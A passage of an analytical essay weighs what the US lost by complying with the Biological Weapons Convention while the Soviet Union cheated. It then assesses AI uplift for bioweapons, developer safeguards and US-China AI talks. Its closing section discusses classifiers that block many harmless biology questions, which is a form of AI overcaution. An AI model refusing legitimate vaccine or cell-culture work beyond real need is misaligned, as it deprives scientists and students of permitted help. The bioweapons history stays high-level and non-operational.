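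This disagreement affects how much verification a treaty needs. Some supporters of the BWC have argued that even a small chance of detection would deter cheating, because the weapons offered so little that few states would risk getting caught with them. Koblentz replies that this argument fails for the states most likely to cheat, since they may value the weapons highly. Even if the weapons are of little real use, a state may build them because its leaders or generals overestimate what they can do. What a rival's leaders believe about a weapon is therefore a better guide to whether they will cheat than how well it would actually work.

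### Does non-use mean that the weapons are useless?

Cross and Klotz write that the historical record "reinforces the idea that the weapons possess no military utility". Armies have fought many wars since 1945 without using biological weapons on a large scale, and almost every country that had an active offensive programme has abandoned it. This is some evidence of low utility, but weaker than it first appears.

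Countries might have refrained from using biological weapons for reasons other than low military utility, including fear of nuclear retaliation, respect for the ban or a lack of opportunity. The Soviet Union prepared its standby factories for a major war that never came, so nobody learned whether it would have used the weapons in one. Iraq is a better test because it had biological weapons in 1991 and lost a war to the United States and its allies without using them. Its leaders may have doubted that the weapons would help, which would imply low military utility, but they may instead have feared retaliation that would destroy the regime.

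The historical evidence also comes mostly from powerful states. Cross and Klotz acknowledge that almost nothing is known about how most leaders judged these weapons, and that only a couple of policy debates, mainly the British and American ones, have left useful records. Both countries had nuclear weapons by the time they gave up biological ones. Their decisions support Meselson's argument about nuclear powers but do not show what a weaker state would conclude.

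Countries have never used hydrogen bombs in war either, and few people would call them useless. The comparison is imperfect, because states deter each other by displaying hydrogen bombs, and a secret biological arsenal cannot deter anyone. A state that hides a weapon for decades and never uses it gets very little for its money. This supports the sceptics, but the Soviet Union's peacetime experience does not show what the weapons might have done in a war.

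The Soviet programme owed much to ambitious scientists, low cost and habit, so its existence is not good evidence that biological weapons are very useful in war. The available evidence suggests they would have given the Soviet Union a modest advantage at best in a war with the United States, most likely behind the lines and only if the attack came as a surprise.

The limited military value of biological weapons does not make them less dangerous to civilians. Meselson argued that the weapons were of little use to the United States, but also wrote that they posed a "devastating threat" to human populations over large areas. These judgements are consistent because many of the weapons' military drawbacks, such as delay and unpredictable spread, do not protect the people who breathe them in. A rival that secretly keeps such weapons could therefore cause enormous harm, even though a country that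 complies loses little by giving up its own.

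## How much did the United States lose by complying?

President Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons in November 1969 and asked for nothing in return. This was more than two years before the BWC opened for signature and more than five before it took effect, so the country's losses from complying with the treaty do not include anything the government had already decided it did not want.

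### What America gave up

American work on biological weapons grew quickly in the early 1940s because intelligence officers wrongly believed that Germany had a programme. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* puts staff at about 4,000 by the end of the war and spending on plants and equipment at more than $40 million. In the 1950s the military expanded the work again, built a large factory in Arkansas and dropped its policy of using the weapons only in retaliation. It then developed weapons to kill people, make them ill and destroy crops.

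The review that ended the programme began in April 1969, mostly because of controversy over chemical weapons. A year earlier, nerve gas had drifted off a military test range in Utah and killed more than 6,000 sheep. The president's science advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable and useless, and the State Department also wanted to give them up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, considered them reliable and an important part of the strategic deterrent. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended giving them up anyway.

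Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. According to NTI, he also had more practical reasons. He was convinced that the weapons had little use on the battlefield and deterred much less than nuclear weapons did. He wanted good publicity while critics were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and he hoped that other countries would follow.

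*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, is more cynical about that last hope. According to the review, American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire a cheap rival to the American nuclear arsenal. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and Nixon's renunciation was meant to mislead other governments into thinking they were not worth the effort.

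On either account, most of Nixon's reasons would still have applied if he had known that the Soviet Union would cheat. Only the hope of setting an example depended on what other countries did, and the Soviet Union, the most important of them, did not follow the example. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet government decided at about the same time to do essentially the opposite.

Nixon kept a good deal when he gave up biological weapons. Henry Kissinger's secret order of the same day (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, 1969) allowed defensive research to continue and directed the CIA to keep monitoring other countries' biological programmes. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal, and it kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The Defense Department tried to save its toxins by classing them as chemical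 weapons, but Nixon gave up toxin weapons too. The Army finished destroying its biological stocks by May 1972, almost three years before the treaty required any country to do so.

### Compared with what?

The natural way to measure what the United States lost by complying is to compare it with a United States that signed the treaty and then cheated, as the Soviet Union did. By cheating, it would have had germ weapons to use in a war. But it would have had to hide them from Congress, the press and its allies, so they could not have served as a deterrent.

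A critic of the treaty may instead compare compliance with a world in which nobody had signed. The United States would then have been free to arm openly and threaten to retaliate, but it would most likely have stayed disarmed, for the same reasons it had already disarmed when no treaty required it to. In that case the treaty took away only its freedom to rearm later, which had some value, but probably not much. Article XIII of the BWC lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States formally found the Soviet Union in violation in 1984 and learned in 1989 how large the violation was, and it stayed in the treaty both times.

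A third comparison is with a United States that complied but spent heavily on vaccines, masks, detectors and hospitals, all of which the BWC permits. If the country was less prepared for a Soviet attack than it could lawfully have been, that shortfall was the result of neglect rather than the treaty.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a state signs such a treaty for twenty years, and an attack by its rival during that time would do $1,000 billion of damage. All the numbers in this example are made up to show the method and are not estimates for the United States. Expected damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

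| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of attack | Expected damage | Own weapons | Defences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the treaty | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rival cheats, state complies | 2% | 20 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Rival cheats, state cheats too | 1.8% | 18 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| No treaty, both arm openly | 2.5% | 25 | 5 | 2 | 32 |
| Rival cheats, state complies with strong defences | 2% | 12 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

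The harm from the breach is 20, the difference between the first two rows. The loss from complying is the second row minus the third, 22 − 25, or −3. The rival's cheating hurt this state badly, but the state is still better off for having kept its own promise. Its own weapons would have reduced its losses by 2 by preventing one attack in ten, but they would also have added 5.

Strong defences cost an extra 4 but save 8 by preventing 40 per cent of the damage. A state that complies without them is therefore 4 worse off than it needed to be, and the treaty is not the cause. The row without a treaty is the most speculative, since it assumes that an open arms race makes an attack more likely. Someone who thinks open weapons deter better than secret ones would put the chance of an attack below 2 per cent and might get the opposite answer.

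To be worth their cost of 5, weapons would have to cut the expected damage from 20 to below 15, which means preventing more than one attack in four. This threshold falls as the damage from an attack rises. If an attack would do $10,000 billion of damage, the expected damage is 200, and weapons that prevent one attack in ten save 20, so complying loses the state 15. (Strong defences still do better, because they save 80 for an extra 4.) If the possible catastrophe was large enough, then, a critic needs to show only that American germ weapons would have had a slight deterrent effect on the Soviet Union. A defender of the treaty has to argue that the effect was close to zero, or that the weapons would have brought dangers of their own.

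### Could the Soviet weapons reach America?

Alibek reported that the Soviet military assigned biological warheads to the long-range SS-18 missile, which could reach American cities. But Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for any missile of that range.

He found two kinds of delivery system, spray tanks for medium bombers and bombs that scattered bomblets. Neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. If he is right, an ordinary Soviet military attack could not have threatened the people of New York or Chicago with these weapons, however much agent the Soviet Union had.

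Alibek (1999) told Congress that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax weapon material and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. Those quantities don't settle the dispute, because a stockpile in Russia could threaten an American city only if something could carry it there. Alibek's rank doesn't settle it either, because he said in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that he had been First Deputy Director of Biopreparat for four years, whereas the missiles belonged to the Ministry of Defence.

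The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. A military staff can assign a role to a weapon, and engineers can begin designing it, long before a working warhead exists. Alibek could have heard of such a plan and mistaken it for a finished system. Leitenberg's finding is better supported, though evidence in the closed military archives could still overturn it.

Leitenberg's ranges also leave out sabotage. Agents who smuggled in a small amount of material would not have needed a bomber, and the US Army's trials had suggested that a covert attack on a city would be easy. Soviet intelligence officers operated in the United States. No evidence has emerged that they planned to spread disease there, but aircraft ranges could not rule out that danger.

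The dispute matters a great deal for judging the harm from the breach, but it hardly changes what the United States lost by complying. Biological warheads on long-range missiles could have spread contagious disease among the survivors of a nuclear war, when few hospitals would have been working. But American germ weapons could not have stopped such a missile. An SS-18 in flight would have looked like a nuclear attack whatever it carried, and the United States would probably have responded as if it were one before anybody fell ill.

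### Europe and the soldiers stationed there

Leitenberg reasons that if Soviet weapons could not reach America, their targets must have been Europe, the NATO forces stationed in and around it, and China. The Soviet breach exposed Americans most in Europe, where the United States had hundreds of thousands of troops and allies it had promised to defend.

This is also the best place to look for a real loss from complying. From 1961, Project 112, the American testing programme, also studied how chemical and biological weapons might serve American strategy. According to NTI, it found that they could support a policy of "gradual deterrence", in which the United States could discourage a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by threatening a chemical or biological attack as an intermediate step, without having to threaten nuclear war at once. Nixon gave up the biological part of that option when he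 renounced biological weapons.

Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, which act within minutes or hours and so were better suited to threatening an invading army than a disease that takes days to appear. The United States also had short-range nuclear weapons in Europe. NATO expected to fight a Soviet invasion on West German soil, where an American biological weapon would have endangered the people it was supposed to protect. Some officers may have regretted losing biological weapons, but it is hard to think of a war in which they would have made much difference.

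The loss looks even smaller if the alternative was to cheat in secret, since Soviet leaders could not fear weapons they did not know about. But many Soviet officials did suspect that the United States had a hidden programme, partly because of false American reports to Soviet spies. The Soviet Union still went on building its own weapons, which suggests that a secret American arsenal would not have discouraged it from doing so. Whether fear of such an arsenal would have stopped Soviet commanders from using their weapons is unknown, because the two countries never went to war.

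### Vaccines, masks and hospitals

The Soviet Union was working on agents that Western vaccines and drugs would not stop. For most of that time Western defenders did not know this, so they could not prepare for it. This was a serious consequence of the breach, but the defenders needed information about what Soviet laboratories were doing, and an American weapons factory would have provided little of it.

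The United States may have lost some knowledge of the threats it faced. People who build weapons learn what to fear, and a country that stops building them may lose that knowledge as its experts retire. Nixon's order partly addressed this problem by permitting research into the offensive side of biological agents where defence required it. American agencies later used that permission freely. NTI describes a 2003 article in which the scholars Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando criticised two such projects. The CIA had built and tested a biological bomb modelled on a Soviet design, and a defence agency had built a small plant, using harmless bacteria, to find out whether terrorists could build one. Wheelis and Dando thought such projects might violate the BWC. Whether or not they did, the treaty did not prevent the United States from studying Soviet weapons, although secrecy about the studies gave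 other countries an excuse to be secretive too.

American preparations to protect civilians from a biological attack were still poor a decade after the breach came to light. In 2001 an exercise called Dark Winter showed that hospitals would cope badly with large numbers of infected patients and even larger numbers of healthy people who feared they were infected. The BWC allowed better preparations. The government may have neglected them because the treaty made the danger seem remote, and if so, part of that neglect counts as a loss from complying. But the government had other reasons to give defence a low priority, including cost and the belief that nuclear weapons would deter an attack.

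More spending on defence also might not have made the country much safer. BioWatch, a system of air samplers that the government later installed in 33 cities, produced 56 false alarms between 2003 and 2011. According to NTI, the planned next version would cost $3.1 billion over five years. In the worked example, strong defences prevent an assumed 40 per cent of the damage from an attack. With the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, the real figure for civilians might have been far lower.

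Little of the money that the United States spent on biological defence after 2001 is a cost of the Soviet breach, though it is the largest sum that anyone might count as one. The foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) puts the spending at almost $30 billion within four years. It lists the discovery of the Soviet programme as one of four causes of official concern in the 1990s. The others were repeated government warnings that biological weapons were spreading, the exposure of Iraq's programme, and the attempts of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, to make such weapons. The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters then increased the concern enormously, and Congress voted the money mainly for defence against terrorists.

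### Trust in treaties

The discovery that a drafter of the BWC had broken it from the start gave opponents of arms control a powerful example. When the United States rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001, its negotiators said that violators could evade the proposed inspections. They also feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. The Soviet case strengthened the first objection, since tens of thousands of people had worked in a programme that outsiders failed to recognise as a weapons programme. But weak inspections would have drawn that objection anyway, and the concern about drug companies' secrets was unrelated to the Soviet violation.

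Other agreements survived the violation. Washington and London kept negotiating with Gorbachev over missiles, tanks and Germany while he lied to them about biological weapons. There is also little sign that the Soviet example led other countries to cheat. Iraq began its covert programme in 1974, before the BWC took effect. Because the Soviet violation was secret, no government could have copied it with any confidence until the 1990s. Leitenberg writes that in mid-2001 American officials suspected about 13 countries of having offensive programmes, and that they later lowered their estimates by between a quarter and a third.

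If the United States had cheated too, the damage to trust would have been worse. The country had a free press, and its armed services had already failed to contain the story about the dead sheep. A secret germ weapons programme would have had a good chance of being exposed within a few years, which would have given the Soviet government the justification it had been claiming all along.

### Paying to convert the Soviet sites

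After 1991 the United States paid to convert Soviet weapons institutes to peaceful work, which was its most direct cost from the Soviet breach. It first supported research by the Soviet programme's former scientists, so that they would stay in Russia and not sell their knowledge abroad. From 2005, according to NTI, it also helped secure and dismantle former biological weapons sites through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which dealt with the remains of the Soviet arsenal. That programme ended in 2012, when Vladimir Putin's government would not renew it on the existing terms.

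The international programmes in Russia never gave priority to biological sites. NTI notes that most of them dealt with nuclear dangers, and that analysts still worry about the security of the country's collections of disease organisms. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published under the same title, quotes the book's warning that corruption at two of the largest institutes could let such organisms reach a foreign government or a terrorist group. *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for a wider American effort for the same reason.

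The money seems to have been well spent. It opened the civilian sites to the donors and may have helped keep knowledge of the weapons from spreading. Leitenberg writes that there was apparently virtually no proliferation from the Soviet programme. We cannot tell how much of this was due to the aid, since some scientists would have stayed at home or refused to sell their skills anyway.

Complying did not cause any of these payments. If the United States had also cheated, the Soviet institutes would still have needed converting, and American ones would have too.

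| Entry | Harm from the breach | Loss from complying |
|---|---|---|
| American cities | Low from the known bombers; possibly severe from missiles or sabotage | None, or very little |
| Allies and forces in Europe | Serious exposure if a major war had come | One possible threat short of nuclear war |
| Vaccines and civil defence | Ignorance of the new Soviet agents | Some lost expertise, perhaps some complacency |
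| Trust in treaties | Moderate, mostly after 1989 | None |
| Converting Soviet sites | About two decades of aid | None |
| An American weapons programme | Not applicable | A saving in money, staff and risk of accidents |

Almost all the large entries are in the middle column, and many of them are risks rather than things that happened. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States or its allies with these weapons, so the actual harm consists of money, mistrust and poorly informed defences.

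### What the Soviet Union got for its money

The Soviet government spent billions of roubles and much scarce foreign currency on its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that it "added nothing to the country's security". The programme also took top graduates when Soviet medicine and agriculture badly needed biologists. Smithson reports that Gorbachev approved another billion dollars for it in 1987, four years before the country collapsed.

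The programme also killed Soviet citizens. The residents of Sverdlovsk are the only people known to have died in large numbers from its anthrax, and the accident there gave the Americans their first strong public evidence of a violation.

In return, the Soviet leadership got weapons that it had to keep secret, so they would have been useful only in a war, which never happened. Soviet biologists benefited most clearly, because their field received money and equipment it might not otherwise have had. The state could have paid for that science openly and at less risk.

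The Soviet Union also saved some effort by reading American publications. Leitenberg complains that the US Defense Department carelessly published technical details of its old biological munitions in 1962 and 1972, and that Soviet designers apparently copied them. If so, the United States contributed slightly to Soviet weapons, and the second publication came after it had given up its own. But complying with the treaty did not require the United States to publish these details.

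The verdict that the programme added nothing is partly hindsight, though the generals had no good evidence that biological weapons would have won them a battle. Soviet planners thought a war with NATO was possible, and they might have defended their standby factories as insurance, which can be worth having even if it is never used. That defence holds only if the weapons would have been useful in such a war.

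### Was America just lucky?

Nixon told the public that his decision would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints". He relied on the intelligence agencies for warning, but they underestimated the Soviet programme for twenty years. A critic can fairly say that he made a promise he could not keep, and that the treaty encouraged Americans to feel safe when they were not.

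The critic can also argue that it is absurd to judge the American decision by the fact that nobody attacked, because this does not show that the risk was small. If the chance of a catastrophe was 2 per cent over the life of the treaty, as in the worked example, the country had a 98 per cent chance of escaping and could easily have mistaken its luck for good policy. The Soviet Union had weapons, standby plants and at least some idea of how to use them in a major war, and such a war was plausible at several moments during the Cold War.

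This argument is right that the United States was lucky: the expected harm from the breach was much larger than the harm that occurred, so the low death toll should not reassure anyone about the next case. But the argument does not show that American cheating would have reduced the danger from Soviet cheating. Unless it would have, that danger is a reason for better intelligence and stronger defences rather than for cheating.

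The complaint that the treaty created false security is harder to assess. If the BWC led officials to relax, it caused some of the country's weakness. But American agencies suspected the Soviet Union despite the treaty, and they could just as easily have watched mainly the wrong sites if the United States had stayed out of it. The public and Congress may have relaxed more than the agencies did, which could have kept civil defence budgets low, but nobody has measured the effect.

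### Would American germ weapons have protected anyone?

Defenders of Nixon's decision reply that germ weapons would have added no protection beyond what nuclear weapons already provided. Nixon seems to have agreed. He reportedly told an aide that if anyone used germs against the United States, the country would respond with nuclear weapons.

The reply is convincing for a large, open attack on American or allied cities. Soviet leaders who were willing to risk nuclear retaliation would hardly have been stopped by the added fear of an epidemic. The reply also holds for a war that had already become nuclear, because deterrence would have failed by then and only shelters, medicine and distance could have helped the survivors.

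A covert attack could have defeated nuclear deterrence, and keeping germ weapons would not have solved that problem. If doctors mistook the outbreak for a natural disease, or investigators could not tell who had caused it, the United States would have had nobody to retaliate against with weapons of any kind.

The reply is weakest for a limited attack in Europe. Suppose Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and spread disease at the ports that American reinforcements had to use, while both sides were trying to avoid nuclear war. An American president might well have refused to risk American cities over an outbreak among dockworkers, and Soviet planners might have counted on that. A threat to retaliate with biological weapons would have been more proportionate and so perhaps easier to believe. The Joint Chiefs' case for keeping the weapons was strongest for this kind of war.

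Even so, the president would have had other ways to reply. Chemical weapons could have closed Soviet supply routes and airfields faster than an epidemic, and he could have ordered conventional attacks on the bases the disease had come from. By the time American germs took effect, the battle for the ports might have been over. American biological weapons would also have had to be publicly known to deter anyone, which the treaty ruled out. Keeping them would have risked an accidental release like the one at Sverdlovsk, and the spread of the technology to countries with no nuclear weapons to fall back on.

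The United States therefore probably lost little by complying, and it may have lost nothing, given the cost and danger of having its own biological arsenal. That conclusion depends heavily on the other weapons it had. A country without nuclear weapons, or one whose rival had gained something that no other weapon could counter, could have lost much more by keeping the same promise.

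## How much does AI now help, and what has been promised?

The United States could easily give up biological weapons because they would have added little to its other weapons. The more AI would otherwise help people make such weapons, the more a pledge to limit that help matters. The best public evidence is about models from mid-2025, which gave beginners modest help at most. Developers report that their 2026 models can help more, particularly people who already have skill and money, but outsiders can check little of this.

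### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly chose 77 who could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that normally screen for dangerous requests.

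The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
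| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the internet group, which had no AI, had one more success than the AI group. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

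Other results point to some benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, though it did not finish more often. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or raised it a good deal. They added this analysis because completion rates were low, and it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance.

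The models often gave wrong details on the task that required the most specialised knowledge, and these errors were hard for beginners to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more did not do better. By the last week, the AI group found the models less helpful than it had in the second week, while the group without AI had become more convinced that it was missing something.

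The trial may understate how much AI can help a beginner today. The models it used are more than a year old, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. But the trial also made the work easier by providing a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and by not requiring participants to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

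### What developers report about their own models

The AI company Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. CB-1 covers kinds of weapons that have already been developed, and CB-2 covers new ones. The summary reports that Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. The company called the risk of catastrophe with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible".

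Anthropic published a stronger statement in June 2026 in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a report on the new models' abilities and the tests the company ran on them. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

These findings are consistent with the trial, because it tested older models on people with almost no training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can get more from a model because they recognise bad answers and know what to ask next. If that is right, AI may currently help a trained scientist more than a lone amateur. A state's own use of AI would then be a larger part of the problem than the public discussion of terrorists implies.

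However, saving an expert's time is not always uplift, because a scientist who finishes in four months instead of six would have succeeded anyway. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff and almost two decades, so a faster start would have changed little. Time matters more to a small group that fears discovery, or to a state that wants a weapon before a war it expects soon. AI could also raise an expert's chance of success by supplying knowledge from a neighbouring field. CB-2 is meant to identify models that could do something like this for new weapons.

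Anthropic chose its own tests and thresholds, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests because they involve dangerous information and models without safeguards. Anthropic has reason to call a model safe if it wants to sell it, but also has reason to warn about it, because a warning advertises how capable the model is. Hong and colleagues also caution that models' scores on written biology questions may overestimate how useful the models are in a laboratory.

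The companies have also begun to publish evidence of what users try to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The users were researchers. Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards. Google reported that one user tried to put together a guide to developing a biological weapon.

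Anthropic could not determine whether the research in its cases was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that nobody announces that they want to build a weapon and kill everybody. The cases therefore show that trained people bring sensitive work to these models, but not that any of those people wanted a weapon, let alone that a model brought them closer to one.

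There is even less evidence on specialised biological models. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that a general AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may have abilities when combined with these tools that tests of either one alone would miss. This is a plausible argument, not a measurement. Specialised tools are usually hard for beginners to use, and an agent that can run them removes part of that difficulty.

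Hong and colleagues expect progress partly because developers have, since their trial, released biology systems that make far fewer errors in the kind of analysis on which the general models failed. Nobody seems to have publicly tested whether these systems help beginners do better in a laboratory. If they do, the modest results of 2025 will soon understate how much AI helps.

### What companies and Chinese regulators have promised

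The most detailed promises so far come from companies and cover models that the companies run themselves. A risk report by Anthropic illustrates what such a promise involves for its more capable models. Classifiers screen conversations as they happen, and staff monitor them afterwards. The company controls who gets exemptions from the screening, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and tries to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic's latest models have stronger restrictions on biological research that could also be used for weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

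These safeguards do not stop everything. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary, Nathan Paxton points to a case in which Claude answered a user whose research could have been used for harm, because the user's stated aim was to weaken a pathogen. Vaccine makers often have the same aim, so blocking the request would have withheld dangerous knowledge, but perhaps from someone with a legitimate purpose.

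China's main guidance on such risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. The first edition, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of their training data. This advice suits open-weight models, which many Chinese companies publish. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off a filter, but would have to train the model further to add knowledge it never had. However, the framework is only guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

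The closest thing to a joint American and Chinese promise is the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), issued by two organisations outside government, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). It draws on unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. The organisations asked governments to help develop technical guardrails for AI in biology, to assess new biological risks together, and to make companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen their orders and customers. They also asked for common standards for overseeing research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Their most specific shared view is that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things.

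The statement is not binding, but its recommendations are practical. Order screening, for example, makes it harder to turn a design on a computer into a physical agent, whichever model produced the design. The two organisations could probably agree because they addressed only misuse by non-state actors. They did not address how either government might use AI in its own biological weapons programme. A government could endorse all seven of their requests while running such a programme, just as the Soviet Union ran one while having no objection to keeping these weapons away from terrorists.

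### The American and Chinese governments

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and they talked mainly about military uses.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping tried again in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, Boeing aircraft and beef, but does not mention AI or biological weapons.

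The United States and China first met for the dialogue in September, on or before the 24th, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Before the meeting, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described it as the first official meeting between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was to lead it.

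Xi was visiting Washington that week, and the White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the countries would continue their dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms but did not adopt "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology.

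On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the summit,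 he had said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

Bessent gave the only specific news, saying on television that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to launching a "major military operation". The first would be a much stricter promise, but without a written text neither government can hold the other to it.

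None of the commitments reported from the three summits mentions biological weapons. The Straits Times listed AI help with building them among the risks that concern both countries, but this was the newspaper's description, not a statement by either government. Officials may have raised the subject in private, and the general phrase about risks could cover it. But a state that wanted to complain about AI help with such weapons could not cite any promise its rival had made in these talks.

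The two governments have started with something like Article V of the BWC, under which parties consult one another when problems arise, but they have no equivalent of Article I, which says what is forbidden. Starting with consultation has some advantages, because officials who know each other could handle an ambiguous case with less risk of panic and could work out definitions before their leaders committed to anything. But consultation works best when both sides know what counts as a violation, and a government that received a message about a suspicious biology project would have made no promise to prevent one.

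Paxton had urged the presidents to take up AI and biological weapons at the September summit. He worried more about what each government might believe than about what the models could do. Chinese leaders could interpret American efforts to stay ahead in AI and deny China access to it as preparation for something worse, including biological weapons. Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the United States after the American programme ended in 1969. Paxton's argument is speculative, since he cites no evidence that Chinese officials think this, but a clear mutual promise would reduce the danger with little effort.

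A formal agreement still seems distant. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" the day after the meeting.

### What keeping such promises costs

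The clearest drawback of safeguards is that they hinder scientists with legitimate questions. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it erred on the side of caution when it could not tell whether research was harmless, because missing a real attack could be so serious. That choice is defensible, but it means the company accepts that it will turn away some people working on vaccines or treatments.

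The number of such people could be large even if the screening is good, because very few biologists want a weapon. As an invented example, suppose a company receives a million sensitive biology questions in a year, 100 of them from people who intend harm. A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of the harmful questions and 1 per cent of the others will block 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the questions it blocks will be harmless.

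The company could make the classifier more lenient. If the classifier wrongly stopped only one harmless question in a thousand, it would block about 1,000 of them. But it might catch only 80 of the 100 harmful questions, letting 20 through instead of five. Whether 9,000 fewer refusals justify 15 more dangerous answers depends on how much those answers would help. If AI gives beginners as little help as the 2025 trial suggests, strict screening of ordinary questions is hard to justify. If it can significantly help a capable group kill thousands of people, refusing another 9,000 harmless questions is a minor harm by comparison.

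The trial also suggests what learners would lose under broad safeguards. AI seemed to help most in the trial with growing cells, a skill that biology students need and that hospitals and drug companies use every day. Blocking this help would deprive many students of a modest benefit in order to slow down very few criminals, who could still learn from the same videos as everyone else. Companies can avoid much of this loss by restricting only the more specialised questions.

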